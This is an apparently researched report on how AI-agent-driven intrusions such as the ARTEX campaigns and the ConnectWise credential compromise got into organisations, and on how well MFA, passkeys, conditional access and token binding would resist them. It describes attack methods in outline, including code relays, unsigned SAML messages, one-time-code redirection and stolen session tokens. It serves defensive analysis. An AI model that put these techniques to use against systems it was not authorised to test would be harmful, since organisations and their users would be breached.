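A human operator stepped in at important decisions throughout, while the agents did the repetitive work. CrowdStrike saw the agents exceed 1,500 commands an hour, while a person typing usually enters at most 40. In one intrusion, planning alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens, 14 times the limit for an entire run on The Last Ones. Much of that may have been the same text reread at each step, and the two counts may not be comparable. The gap still suggests that real attackers will sometimes use far more tokens than testers allow.

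These reports show the effect of endpoint protection more clearly than that of any other control. The FBI records that this protection blocked several attempts to move to domain controllers. Trent recounts that at a pharmaceutical company, the Vapor Panda operator told the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's own endpoint software. The operator evidently wanted to avoid the protection, and an attacker could do so if the company had left some machines uncovered.

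### Entry routes and the controls that would have applied

The FBI lists 15 ways ARTEX users gained initial access, which the table groups by kind of weakness. The last two columns are inferences from how each control works, since nobody has tested the controls against these attacks.

| Way in | Examples from the FBI's list | Controls likely to help | Controls unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
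| Password logins | Weak administrator passwords; leaked passwords and stolen VPN settings | MFA, conditional access | Account lockout, if the attacker already has the password |
| Exposed secrets | Administrator passwords left in the code of public web pages | Removing and replacing the secret; MFA if a person uses the login | Account lockout |
| Flaws in software and its configuration | Ten kinds, including database injection, open file uploads and missing login checks | Repairing the flaw; a WAF in some cases | MFA and lockout on the normal login page |
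| Trusted partners | A supplier's stolen login; cloud accounts that trust another company's account | Narrow permissions and conditional access for partners | MFA that covers only the company's own staff |

Ten of the 15 entries are flaws that strict login rules would not have fixed. But each entry is a kind of attack rather than an individual intrusion, so weak passwords could still account for most intrusions.

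The missing information matters most for password logins. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026) also reports that, besides the nine confirmed intrusions, Vapor Panda sprayed passwords or scanned for credentials at at least 12 other organisations. The available accounts do not show whether any of those passwords worked, or whether lockout or a second factor then stopped the login. If the agents found valid passwords and still could not get in, these organisations would be among the best evidence that MFA works.

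Exposed secrets are harder to protect with login controls because many belong to programs. A backup script that logs in with a key has nobody to approve a prompt on a phone. Zorz cites Microsoft's finding that attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for leaked keys and passwords, then used the valid ones to enter companies' cloud systems. In one case the agent went from searching to stealing data in five minutes. Lockout doesn't stop an attacker who has a valid key. Accepting the key only from the company's own servers could have helped, as could replacing it as soon as it leaked, although such a fast attack leaves little time to do so.

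According to Trent, Vapor Panda also forged an administrator's token using keys from a 2022 export of a mail server. The organisation had never replaced the keys. A forged token bypasses MFA, as a stolen one does.

The FBI found that ARTEX was especially effective against overlooked systems such as supplier portals, employee applications and the servers behind mobile apps. Companies build many of these systems themselves, so "unpatched" is often the wrong word for their software flaws. No vendor will issue a patch, and the company has to find and repair the flaws itself.

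A WAF might have blocked some of these attacks, such as database injection, which puts recognisable fragments of code into a web request. A request to a page that should require a login but doesn't would be harder for it to detect, because the request may look normal. The FBI also saw agents make more than 500 requests while looking for hidden parts of a website. A rate limit could have slowed that search, but it is unclear from the alert whether the site had one.

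One flaw on the list lets an attacker bypass MFA. When an employee logs in through an identity provider, the provider sends the application a message confirming who they are, often in a format called SAML. The provider signs the message so that the application can verify where it came from. Some applications did not require a signature, so an attacker could write their own message and log in as somebody else. Even if the identity provider required a security key from every employee, the attacker would never have been asked for one. A company with this flaw could therefore have truthfully told a survey that it used MFA and still been open to the attack.

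When a company trusts an outside partner, the login that lets an attacker in may take place at the partner. ARTEX users entered through suppliers' accounts and through cloud accounts that accepted an outside partner's identity, and the compromise of ConnectWise's backup service gave attackers a route towards many customers at once. A customer can require MFA for its own staff and still admit a supplier with weaker checks. The FBI's list does not show which checks the victims required.

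### The NCSC's claim that good practice would prevent nearly all of it

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, assesses these attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its central claims. None of the exploited weaknesses was "new or novel", and established good practice could prevent nearly everything the agency had seen. The agents' tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker could not already get, but the speed, cost and persistence of the attacks had changed.

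Other investigators of these attacks largely agreed. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Kapko that only the attacks' speed and scale were new, and Amazon's researchers had drawn a similar conclusion from the FortiGate campaign. This agreement is good evidence that attackers were mostly exploiting known kinds of weakness. It is weaker evidence of how much any one control reduces their success, because all these investigators learn mainly from detected attacks.

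The NCSC's evidence includes incidents that organisations reported. Companies have little reason to report a login that MFA refused, and many would not notice that an AI agent had made it. Without data on failed attempts, even a clear pattern among the victims can mislead. In an invented example, attackers try 1,000 companies and get into 37, of which 30 had no MFA and seven did. If 300 of the 1,000 companies lacked MFA, the attackers got into 10% of the companies without it and 1% of those with it. If 810 lacked it, they got into 3.7% of both groups, and MFA made no difference. The reports on ARTEX do not contain the numbers needed to tell these two cases apart.

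Survivorship bias also affects the claim that nothing was new. Martin reports that the NCSC considers current tools noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warns that later ones may be quieter. A quiet agent that used an unknown flaw would be less likely to appear in incident reports. Such attacks may be rare, but their absence from the reports is not strong evidence that they didn't happen.

The word "preventable" also needs care, because almost any intrusion looks preventable once investigators have found the weakness behind it. Beforehand, a company has to secure every login page, key and forgotten portal, because an attacker needs only one mistake. *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, a blog post by the security company TrustedSec, argues that many obscure applications used to be safe mainly because nobody would spend hours examining them. AI agents can now examine them with little human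 effort. The post also points out that each attempt gives the defender a chance to detect or block the source, and it recommends that companies stop tolerating endless automated probing.

The NCSC's conclusion also depends on the models that attackers were using. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that a week later, after the Astra models had solved Zero Energy, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and urged organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet. The two statements are compatible because the first concerned attacks that had already happened, many of them with cheap models, while the second responded to what stronger models had done in a laboratory. If attackers gain unrestricted use of models that strong, they may rely less on familiar mistakes.

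The attackers' own records partly correct for survivorship bias because they include failures, as the FortiGate attacker's notes did. Vapor Panda's ARTEX controller also intermittently exposed its target files and the agents' transcripts. But investigators see such records only when an attacker is careless, and careless attackers may also be easier to stop. The published findings from both sets of files also do not count how many logins failed at a second factor, a lockout or a blocked address. Identity providers are better placed to supply those counts because they process both refused and successful logins.

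## What Microsoft and Google measured about multi-factor authentication

Microsoft and Google check logins for billions of accounts, and their researchers have used the companies' records to estimate how much multi-factor authentication (MFA) helps. Their most detailed data come from 2018 and 2022, before attackers had capable AI agents, so the results are partly out of date. The best-known figure is that MFA cuts the risk of account compromise by more than 99%. That is a reasonable guide to the many simple attacks of those years, but a poor estimate of how much MFA would reduce an AI agent's chance of breaking into a company.

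### Four kinds of second factor

Suppose Northmere Freight uses text-message codes. After an employee types the right password, the login service sends a short numeric code to the employee's phone and waits for the employee to type it in. Anyone who learns the code while it is valid can use it. An attacker can trick the employee into revealing it, or persuade the phone company to move the employee's number to another phone. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019), a study by Google and New York University, notes that text codes may stay valid for hours or even days.

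An authenticator app calculates the code on the phone. The app and the login service share a secret key, and both combine it with the current time to get the same digits. No code crosses the phone network, and each one expires after 30 to 60 seconds. But the employee still has to type the code into a login page, and a fake page can collect it as easily as the real one.

With push approval, the employee confirms a login by tapping "yes" on their phone instead of entering a code. An attacker has no code to copy and must get the employee to approve the login. Some attackers send repeated requests until the employee gives in, a tactic known as MFA fatigue. Some services prevent careless approvals by requiring the employee to type a number from the login page into the phone, but a fake login page can display the same number.

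With a passkey or security key, the employee never sees the secret, so they have no code to read out to a caller. A passkey is usually stored on a phone or laptop, while a security key is a small separate device. To log in, the employee uses a fingerprint or PIN, or touches the device.

### Why a passkey's answer is useless to a false site

Attackers often get around codes with a relay, also called an adversary-in-the-middle attack. The employee types a password into a fake page, and the attacker's server passes it to the real site. When the real site asks for a code, the fake page asks the employee for it and passes that on too. The real site receives the correct password and code, so it lets the attacker in.

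With a passkey, the login goes as follows:

1. When the employee sets up the passkey, the device creates two linked keys for Northmere's login address. It keeps the private key and gives the public key to the login service. The private key can sign messages, while the public key can only check signatures.
2. At each login, the service sends a long random number that it will accept only once.
3. The browser notes the address of the page it is actually showing, and the device looks for a key that belongs to that address.
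4. The device signs the random number together with the address.
5. The service checks the signature with the public key, and confirms that the number and the address are the right ones.

An attacker with a perfect copy of the page at a slightly different address can fetch a random number from the genuine service and pass it to the employee's browser. But the device has no key for the false address, so it doesn't answer, even if the employee notices nothing wrong with the page. If a faulty device signed anyway, its signature would cover the false address and the genuine service would reject it. The attacker couldn't correct the address afterwards, because any change would invalidate the signature.

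This protection covers only the login, so malware on the employee's laptop can still steal the session token. Offering a weaker alternative on the same login page also undoes much of the benefit. If Northmere sends a text code to anyone who claims to have lost their key, an attacker can make that claim. Google's system guarded against this by not letting someone who failed a strong check choose a weaker one.

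### Google's study of login challenges

Doerfler and colleagues studied login challenges, the extra proof of identity that Google required when a login looked suspicious. MFA requires a second factor more routinely but uses many of the same methods. The researchers took accounts and logins that other evidence had linked to attackers and counted how often the attackers passed a challenge between February and May 2018.

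The researchers sorted the attacks into three groups. The automated group contained 300,000 challenges to bots that tried leaked or guessed passwords. The bulk phishing group contained 50,867 challenges to attackers who had tricked people into giving up their passwords. The targeted group contained 453 challenges to attackers who had singled out the owners of 214 accounts.

Text codes stopped 100% of the automated attacks, 96% of the bulk phishing and 76% of the targeted attacks. Push approvals stopped 100%, 99% and 90%. Doerfler and colleagues suggested that push approvals did better against phishing because they showed the device and location of the attempted login, which gave the account holder a reason to refuse. They thought targeted attacks succeeded more often because the attackers had better tools and more time for each victim.

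The 100% figure for automated attacks may overstate the protection. The researchers warned that they had probably underestimated what bots could do, because some bots may only have been checking whether a password worked and not trying to answer the challenge. An AI agent that reached the same challenge could try to get past it.

Security keys also stopped every attack, but the samples were very small. The margins of error were 25 percentage points for bots and 28 for phishing, which implies perhaps a dozen or so attempts in each group, and only two targeted attacks faced a security key. The keys' design is stronger evidence that they resist phishing than these counts are.

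Accounts without a linked phone were much less well protected. Google (2019) explained in its own summary that it might fall back on questions such as where the user last signed in. These stopped bots, but protection against phishing could drop to 10%, because an attacker can put the same question on a fake page.

### Microsoft's study of company accounts

Google's study concerned Google accounts in general. An employee's account usually gives access to more valuable data, so attackers may put more effort into it. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) covered accounts that organisations ran on Azure Active Directory, the Microsoft service now called Entra ID. All six researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells the service.

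Specialists at Microsoft reviewed a sample of suspicious sessions from 22 April to 22 September 2022 and decided in each case whether an attacker had got in. They confirmed 1,525 compromised accounts with MFA and 15,195 without it. Most compromises never reach such a review, so the researchers borrowed a method that epidemiologists use for conditions that people underreport:

estimated compromises = confirmed compromises ÷ share of all compromises that the reviewers saw

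They put that share at roughly 2.6% for accounts with MFA and 0.2% for accounts without it. After a small statistical correction, this gave 59,414 compromised accounts with MFA, or 0.0079% of that group, and 7,085,925 without it, or 1.0071%. The cut in risk is then

1 − 0.0079% / 1.0071% = 99.22%.

Much of this result depends on the estimated shares. The confirmed compromises differ by a factor of 10 between the two groups, but the estimated totals differ by a factor of 119. If the reviewers had seen the same share of compromises in both groups, the same counts would imply a cut of about 91%. Meyer and colleagues did not explain why the shares differ so much. Their estimates may well be right, but the method is not precise enough to justify the second decimal place in 99.22%.

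Nobody assigned MFA to accounts at random. Organisations that required it may also have had better passwords and more attentive administrators, which would make MFA look more effective than it was. But organisations may have given it first to the accounts attackers most wanted, which would make it look less effective.

A smaller part of the study is more useful for thinking about capable attackers because it excludes the millions of wrong guesses that would have failed without MFA. Among 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 that had MFA and where attackers had demonstrably tried the password. MFA stopped 98.56% of these attacks, so attackers got into roughly 113 accounts, or about one in 70.

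In the table, Google's figures are the share of challenges that attackers failed to pass, while Microsoft's are the share of attacks that succeeded when the attacker had the password.

| Second factor | What an attacker needs | Stopped in Google's study: automated / bulk phishing / targeted | Got through in Microsoft's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | The code, or control of the phone number | 100% / 96% / 76% | 1.66% |
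| App code | The code, before it expires | 100% / 94% / no figure | 0.99% |
| Push approval | A tap from the account holder | 100% / 99% / 90% | 0.97% |
| Security key or passkey | The device itself, or a way round the check | 100% / 100% / two of two attacks (security keys only) | No figure |

### Microsoft's figures for 2025 and 2026

Microsoft (2025) stated in its annual Digital Defense Report that modern MFA still reduces the risk of identity compromise by more than 99%. In its announcement of the report, *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), the company said instead that MFA can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. These quantities differ because a login attempt with a wrong password fails whether or not the account has MFA, so the share of attacks blocked can be close to 100% even if MFA contributed little.

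In the report's data for April to June 2025, password spraying and other forms of guessing made up more than 97% of identity attacks. Theft of session tokens by malware accounted for 2.4%, relay attacks for 0.24% and direct attacks on MFA for 0.0033%.

Microsoft also analysed one password-spraying attack on 12.2 million accounts. Only 1.5% of the login attempts had the right password and then failed at MFA. Microsoft plausibly attributed the low figure to how few of these accounts used MFA. Measuring MFA's effectiveness would also require the number of attempts that had the right password and succeeded.

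The 2026 edition covers the year to June 2026, during which Microsoft (2026) analysed about 31 million identity risk detections a day on average. Many of these warnings may be false alarms or repeated attempts by the same attacker. On its page for the report, Microsoft again names phishing-resistant MFA, passkeys and tight control of administrators' access among the best safeguards.

According to a summary by a Microsoft employee, Microsoft (2026) had seen AI-orchestrated intrusions that resembled JADEPUFFER, an automated ransomware attack from early July 2026. The attackers consistently got in through internet-facing services with known software flaws, so MFA on the staff login would not have stopped them at that stage. There were still few such intrusions, and people still had a meaningful role in directing most complex attacks.

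### Why the 99% figure does not transfer to AI agents

An overall success rate for MFA depends on the mix of attacks:

overall share stopped = sum of (share of each kind of attack × share of that kind stopped)

Based on Google's results, text codes would stop 99.7% of attacks if 97% were automated, 2% were bulk phishing and 1% were targeted. If the mix were 50%, 30% and 20%, they would stop 94%. Attackers would get through about 19 times as often with the second mix, even though the codes are equally effective against each type of attack in both. Both mixes are invented, but the first is close to what Microsoft saw in 2025.

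An AI agent does not clearly belong to any of Google's groups. It is automated, so one operator can run many copies, but it can also study one company for hours as a targeted attacker would. The better starting estimate for text codes, 100% or 76%, therefore depends on how the agent responds to the challenge, and neither company's data is enough to determine that.

Estimates of the current mix of identity attacks vary widely by source. In a survey by SANS (2026), an organisation that trains security staff, credential phishing accounted for 35% of identity attacks, MFA fatigue for 26% and token hijacking for 23%. In Microsoft's count, all direct attacks on MFA together made up 0.0033%. Both could be accurate, since Microsoft's systems record vast numbers of failed guesses, while survey respondents are more likely to remember attacks that caused them trouble. The survey may be more useful for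 estimating an attacker's success, though it relies on what organisations noticed.

The two companies also measured risk per account, but an attacker needs only one account to enter a company. Northmere has 400 accounts. If each independently faced the same risk as in Microsoft's 2022 data, the probability of attackers compromising at least one within five months would be 98% without MFA and 3% with it. If Northmere left MFA off 20 accounts, the 3% would rise to about 21%. These figures are only illustrative, because real compromises probably cluster in badly run organisations.

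An attacker who has correct passwords is much more likely to get in. With the passwords of 50 Northmere employees and a failure rate of 1.44% per account, an attacker would get into at least one account about half the time, again assuming the outcomes were independent. Microsoft measured that rate on attackers who mostly had many other targets to try, whereas an agent instructed to break into one particular company has more reason to persist.

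MFA can only reduce attacks that go through a login. Microsoft's 2025 report cites data from the security company Intel 471 on access brokers, criminals who break into organisations and sell the access. Brokers got in with credentials in 80% of cases and through software vulnerabilities in 17%. If MFA stopped 99% of the credential attacks and none of the others, break-ins would fall by about 79%. If AI agents used credentials in only 20% of their attacks, their break-ins would fall by about 20%. The real reduction could be smaller, because an agent that fails at the login page can then look for a software flaw.

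### Flaws in how companies build MFA

Google and Microsoft studied login systems that large specialist teams maintain. Many companies write part of the login process themselves, and a mistake there can make the second factor useless.

The Hacker News' *An AI Agent Found a Critical OTP Bypass in Production* (2026) describes such a mistake on the website of an insurer with millions of users. The security company Reflectiz had permission to test the site with an AI agent. The site normally texted a one-time code to the phone number on the customer's account. The agent read the code behind the site's pages and noticed that the login request seemed to determine how and where the one-time code was sent. When the agent tested this, the server sent a one-time code to an email inbox the agent controlled, without checking that the address belonged to the account.

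The agent logged in with the code, and its safety rules then stopped the test. Reflectiz reported the flaw to the insurer. A criminal would still have needed certain details that identify a customer, but not the customer's phone. The story comes from the company that sells the agent, in what appears to be a sponsored article that does not name the insurer. It is still believable because the flaw is simple and well known. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, includes a check for it in its testing guide.

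The only source for a more dramatic case is David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, who told CNN in November 2026 that he was responding to a breach at an unnamed customer. According to Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA* (2026), Kennedy said AI agents had probed the company's systems, used valid credentials and exploited a flaw in how an application handled two-factor authentication. They then stole a substantial amount of data and encrypted the entire file system, all within 14 minutes. The company noticed nothing for about four and a half hours, until its systems began to fail.

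Nobody has independently verified this account, as IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* (2026) also points out, and the flaw is not public. The summaries differ on whether Kennedy meant more than 30 agents or more than 30 types of agent. If the account is right, the company did have a second factor and the agents had obtained at least one valid login. It would not show that AI agents can defeat MFA in general, because the weakness was in one application.

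Such flaws in the server's checks can expose every account at once, including those of careful employees, and better phishing training would not help. With the failures in Microsoft's study, when one employee in 70 falls for a trick, the other 69 accounts remain safe. Like the unsigned login messages that ARTEX users exploited, a faulty server check also leaves a company believing that it has MFA.

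AI agents seem well suited to finding these mistakes. Finding the insurer's flaw required patient reading and a good guess about how the server would behave, and the Astra models worked the same way in Zero Energy. A range with a standard, correctly configured MFA product would not test this skill, and a range with a planted flaw would show only whether the agent could find that flaw. Estimating how much MFA protects real companies also requires knowing how many of them have such flaws, which neither Google nor Microsoft measured.

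### What AI-written phishing changes

Language models can write a convincing message in any language and adapt it to the recipient's job, employer and recent activities. This could affect how many employees type their password into a fake page and, separately, how often the attacker then gets past the second factor.

By Google's figures, if AI let bulk phishers do as well as the targeted attackers of 2018, their success rate would rise from 4% to 24% against text codes and from 1% to 10% against push approvals. If better messages also doubled the number of employees who entered their passwords, attackers would steal twelve times as many accounts protected by text codes. This is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because the targeted attackers may have succeeded for reasons other than good writing, such as control of a victim's phone number.

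The technical side of phishing was already easy. Tycoon2FA, for example, rents out ready-made fake login pages that can relay codes. Its customers did not need AI to run a relay, so AI mainly helps them research and persuade victims.

So far there is little direct evidence of how large this effect is. Microsoft counted 32% more identity-based attacks in the first half of 2025 and suggested that this "may reflect" AI-written lures. But more than 97% of identity attacks that spring were password guesses, which need no lure. Phishing volumes also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that Tycoon2FA's volume fell by 54% in January 2026, rose by 44% in February and fell by 15% in March, largely because of an operation against the service. An effect of AI would be hard to see among changes of that size.

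Passkeys stop a phishing relay even when an employee believes the false page, because the employee's device has no key for that page's address. With text codes, app codes and push approvals, the company depends on employees recognising the trick, and AI may make that harder every year. An attacker facing passkeys has to persuade someone to use a weaker login method, approve a malicious application or install software that steals session tokens. AI-written messages can help with all of these, so passkeys would reduce phishing of passwords and codes much more than they would reduce deception as a whole.

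## The ConnectWise compromise: stolen sessions, partner access and conditional access

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) checks a person at login. It does not check the session afterwards or apply to programs that log in by themselves. In October 2026, attackers entered the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 160 organisations through a backup application the organisations had approved. The application logged in with its own credential, so no employee saw an MFA prompt.

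The application belonged to ConnectWise, which sells software to managed service providers (companies that run IT systems for other businesses). Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft later named Storm-0940 as one of six groups that used the AI attack tool ARTEX.

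### From password guessing to a trusted application

Storm-0940 began by guessing passwords. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Storm-0940 targeted 327 accounts at eight organisations in the four days to 14 October and failed more than 151,000 times. Nearly 98% of the responses were lockouts, according to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026). If locked accounts reject logins without checking the password, only about 3,000 guesses were checked, or nine to ten per account. Lockouts probably limited the guessing a great deal, but these figures do not show whether the accounts also required a second factor.

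The next day the attackers changed their approach. Each Microsoft 365 customer has a tenant, a section of Microsoft's cloud with its own users, files and settings. If Northmere Freight approves another company's backup application, Northmere's tenant gains a local identity for that application, called a service principal. The application's registration and credentials stay in the maker's tenant. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) points out that customers don't directly control the security of such applications.

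The attackers had obtained the credential for ConnectWise Cloud Backup, formerly called SkyKick. According to IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026), the security company Huntress saw somebody use the credential between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC on 15 October to request access in one customer's tenant after another, a few seconds apart. The credential was a client assertion, a signed statement that proves an application's identity to the login service, and no customer action could have produced it.

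A backup service needs read access to mailboxes, files and directory data to copy them, and write access to restore them. The attackers gained those permissions. Decipher's *Ongoing Microsoft 365 Campaign Abuses ConnectWise App* (2026) quotes Microsoft's assessment that these permissions probably included the right to read and change directory data, which covers users and groups.

In one tenant, a related ConnectWise application made itself a Global Administrator, the role with the widest control over a tenant. A script then added new secrets to two other applications, one of them Huntress's own security product. The sequence took about five minutes. The secrets were valid until 2028, so they would have kept working after ConnectWise cancelled the stolen credential. Huntress did not tie this to the same operator, because it happened two and a half hours before the other sign-ins and the log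 had no source address. However, Microsoft reported similar changes to credentials and privileged roles in several of the tenants that Storm-0940 entered.

Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on 15 October, found the misuse of its application identities two days later and took several services offline. ConnectWise's chief technology officer, David Raissipour, told Kovar (2026), in *ConnectWise CTO*, that a couple of logins in the company's test environment had lacked two-factor authentication. He did not say that the attackers used those logins, and it is unclear how they first obtained the credential. The missing second factor may have exposed customers whose own MFA was working, though it may be unrelated to the attack.

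It is also unclear how much the AI agents contributed. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes its data as consistent with Microsoft's account and the activity as "scripted tooling, steered by an operator". Once the attacker had a working credential, an ordinary script could have requested access from a list of tenants. Agents may have mattered more in getting the credential or in exploring the tenants afterwards.

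### How many tenants the attackers entered

The most widely quoted figure is more than 2,250 tenants. The FBI wrote that the compromise "enabled access to" that many, but Kapko quotes Microsoft as saying that Storm-0940 used ARTEX to "reach" them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Ties Storm-0940 to Compromised ConnectWise Application Credentials* (2026) explains that the figure refers to attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches.

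Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins in 162 tenants by the evening of 16 October. Two days later, Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, put Huntress's count at roughly 173. If all of these were among the 2,250 tenants that Microsoft counted the attackers as trying, the confirmed sign-ins covered just under 8% of them. The true share is probably higher, because Huntress can see only some of the tenants. In November, Security Buzz's *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) gave a figure of nearly 1,000, which would raise the share to about 44% if it refers to successful sign-ins.

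A successful sign-in does not show that the attackers took anything. Huntress examined one tenant's log in detail and found no sign that they had opened mail or files. But that log does not record directory reads made through the same interface.

The attack's reported speed of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute probably describes only the earlier password guessing. Microsoft gave the same figure as the peak rate of failures in that guessing. At that rate, one attempt at each of 2,250 tenants would take 47 seconds. Huntress saw sign-ins over 141 minutes, and spreading the attempts over that period gives one tenant every 3.8 seconds, which matches what Huntress observed.

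Also on 15 October, the attackers tried to sign in to 16 tenants in fields such as national security and critical minerals. Most of these organisations used no ConnectWise products. Where the application was absent, the sign-in failed because the credential had no service principal to log in to. This was not a randomised comparison, but the mechanism is simple enough to attribute those failures to the missing application.

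### What the login service hands out

When a Northmere payroll clerk logs in, the identity provider usually issues two session tokens. The clerk's software sends an access token with every request to email or another service, and this token typically expires after about an hour. A refresh token often lasts for weeks and lets the software get new access tokens without making the clerk log in again. Browsers keep cookies that serve much the same purpose.

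The tokens also record how the clerk logged in. If the clerk used a passkey, an attacker who copies the tokens benefits from that login without needing the passkey. MFA made the original login safer, but it did not make the tokens harder to copy.

A machine account is an identity for a program, such as one that runs nightly backups. Microsoft calls these workload identities and says that they cannot perform MFA and have to store their credentials somewhere. A program running on its own usually doesn't need a refresh token, because it can present its stored credential whenever it needs a new access token. A thief who has the credential can do the same until the owner cancels it.

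A token's permissions determine what it allows. An application with delegated permissions acts for a logged-in person and can do only what that person could. If it has application permissions instead, it acts on its own, often across the whole organisation. For example, an application with delegated access to the clerk's mail can read one mailbox, while a backup service with application permissions may be able to read all 400. The ConnectWise sign-ins involved no user, so the attackers must have relied on application permissions.

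### How conditional access reaches a decision

An identity provider applies conditional access when somebody asks for a token. In Microsoft's version, the decision works roughly as follows:

1. The service gathers signals about the request, including the account, the application, the internet address, the device and an estimate of risk.
2. It finds every policy whose conditions match those signals.
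3. If any matching policy says "block", it refuses the request. Otherwise it adds up what the matching policies demand, such as MFA and a managed device.
4. It issues a token if the request meets all the demands. If something is missing that the person can supply, such as a second factor, it asks for it.

If no conditional access policy matches a request, a valid credential is enough to get a token. An attacker with several possible routes can therefore look for an account or application that the policies don't cover.

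A conditional access policy can require a login to come from a compliant device. Management software on each laptop reports whether it meets requirements such as disk encryption and current updates, and the laptop proves its identity with its own key. This blocks logins from the attacker's own computer, but not from a compliant laptop that the attacker controls.

Normally, an email service accepts an access token until it expires, even if the company has since disabled the account. With continuous access evaluation, the identity provider notifies the service of such events, and the service can also reject a token sent from a forbidden IP address. Both protections depend on the service supporting the feature and on a person or system detecting the problem.

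Token binding makes the copied token less useful. The laptop keeps a private key, ideally in a security chip that never releases it, and the identity provider links the refresh token to that key. To use the token, the laptop must sign a message with the key, which another computer cannot do. Applications that don't support binding still accept unbound tokens, and malware on the clerk's laptop may be able to make the laptop sign.

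### One stolen token against all four controls

Suppose the clerk logs in at 9:00 on a Northmere laptop and receives an access token that expires at 10:00. At 9:20, malware copies the access token and the refresh token to an attacker abroad.

If Northmere has only a conditional access rule that blocks foreign addresses, the attacker can read the clerk's email for 40 minutes, because the email service checks only that the access token is genuine and current. When the token expires at 10:00, the attacker has to request a new one from the identity provider, and the rule blocks the request. An attacker who routed the request through a home connection in Northmere's country would get past the rule.

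A device compliance rule may not help here, because the tokens came from a compliant laptop and can carry a record of that. The identity provider may therefore treat the attacker's request as coming from the same device. The rule works much better against a fake login page, because the attacker's server has to complete the login itself. The server cannot prove that it is a Northmere laptop, so it never receives a token.

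Continuous evaluation would let the email service reject the attacker's first request, at 9:20, because it comes from a foreign IP address. If the attacker used a domestic address, the service would keep accepting requests until Northmere noticed the attack and revoked the clerk's sessions. If Northmere did that at 9:40, the attacker would lose access within minutes.

Token binding would stop the attacker at 10:00, whatever address they used and even if nobody had noticed the theft, because the refresh token would not work without the laptop's key. If only the refresh token is bound, the attacker still has access for the first 40 minutes. A person might spend that time reading a few messages, but one ARTEX attack on a cloud system went from searching to stealing data in five minutes. Short-lived tokens give less protection against faster attackers, which makes controls that act on the first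 request more valuable.

If the attacker instead works through the infected laptop, the device, address and key are all correct, so none of the four controls blocks the attack. Endpoint protection would have to stop it.

### How common token theft is

Token theft by malware was a small part of the identity attacks Microsoft counted in spring 2025, but it made up at least 80% of those that were not password guesses. It also accounted for nearly a quarter of the attacks in the SANS survey, so it seems to be common among attackers who do more than guess passwords.

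*Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) cites a Google Cloud report for the first half of 2026 that attributes 83% of breaches to identity compromise. That figure is too broad to use as a rate of token theft, since identity compromise can also mean a stolen password or key.

None of these figures measures how many stolen tokens worked, how many companies bind their tokens, or how often a bound token stopped an attacker. They also don't come from controlled comparisons, so they can't be used to calculate a percentage for token binding's effectiveness, as Google and Microsoft did for MFA. The case for token binding rests on its design and is strong, but it applies only to supported applications.

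### The same controls against the ConnectWise credential

Conditional access can cover some machine accounts. Microsoft's rollout guide *071* describes two options, accepting a program's logins only from specified internet addresses or blocking programs that look risky. The address rule seems well suited to this case because Cloud Backup's legitimate traffic normally came from private addresses inside Microsoft's cloud, whereas the attackers used an ordinary hosting provider.

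But customers could not apply such a rule to Cloud Backup. Microsoft's documentation, as of May 2026, limits these policies to single-tenant applications that an organisation has registered in its own tenant, and excludes third-party and multitenant applications. Cloud Backup was both. Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, quotes Microsoft describing the incident as a compromise "of a multi-tenant application". Even if a Northmere administrator had required a passkey and a managed laptop from every employee, no conditional access rule would have applied to this login.

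The table compares this credential with the clerk's stolen tokens. All its entries except the exclusion from conditional access are inferences from how the controls work.

| Control | Clerk's tokens, copied to another computer | ConnectWise's application credential |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional access | Refuses a forbidden address when the attacker renews the access token | Customers could not apply it to this kind of application |
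| Device compliance | May miss tokens copied from a compliant laptop | No employee device to check |
| Continuous access evaluation | Can end access within minutes of a detected problem | Probably did not cover the application |
| Token binding | Stops renewal on another computer | No obstacle, because the attackers requested their own tokens |

Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* supports only applications that companies build for their own business, and only when they send requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data. The attackers did use Graph, but a vendor's backup product is probably not one of the supported applications. Even if it were, a customer would have had to notice the intrusion and disable the application, and in the fastest known case the damage took five minutes.

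Token binding fails here for a different reason. It protects a token that an attacker copies from its rightful holder, but Storm-0940 held the credential itself and could request new tokens, which the login service would have bound to the attackers' own machine. A defence would have had to protect the credential, for instance by keeping its private key in hardware that signs requests but never releases the key. An attacker in control of ConnectWise's servers might still have used the hardware to sign, but only while that control lasted.

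Customers had better options outside these four controls. Those not using the application could have removed it, and the failed attempts on tenants without it show that this closes the route completely. Those that needed backups could have narrowed the application's permissions. That would not have prevented the sign-in, but it could have kept the application from making itself an administrator or adding secrets to other applications. It is hard to say how far customers could have narrowed these permissions, because a backup service needs write access to mailboxes and files to restore them.

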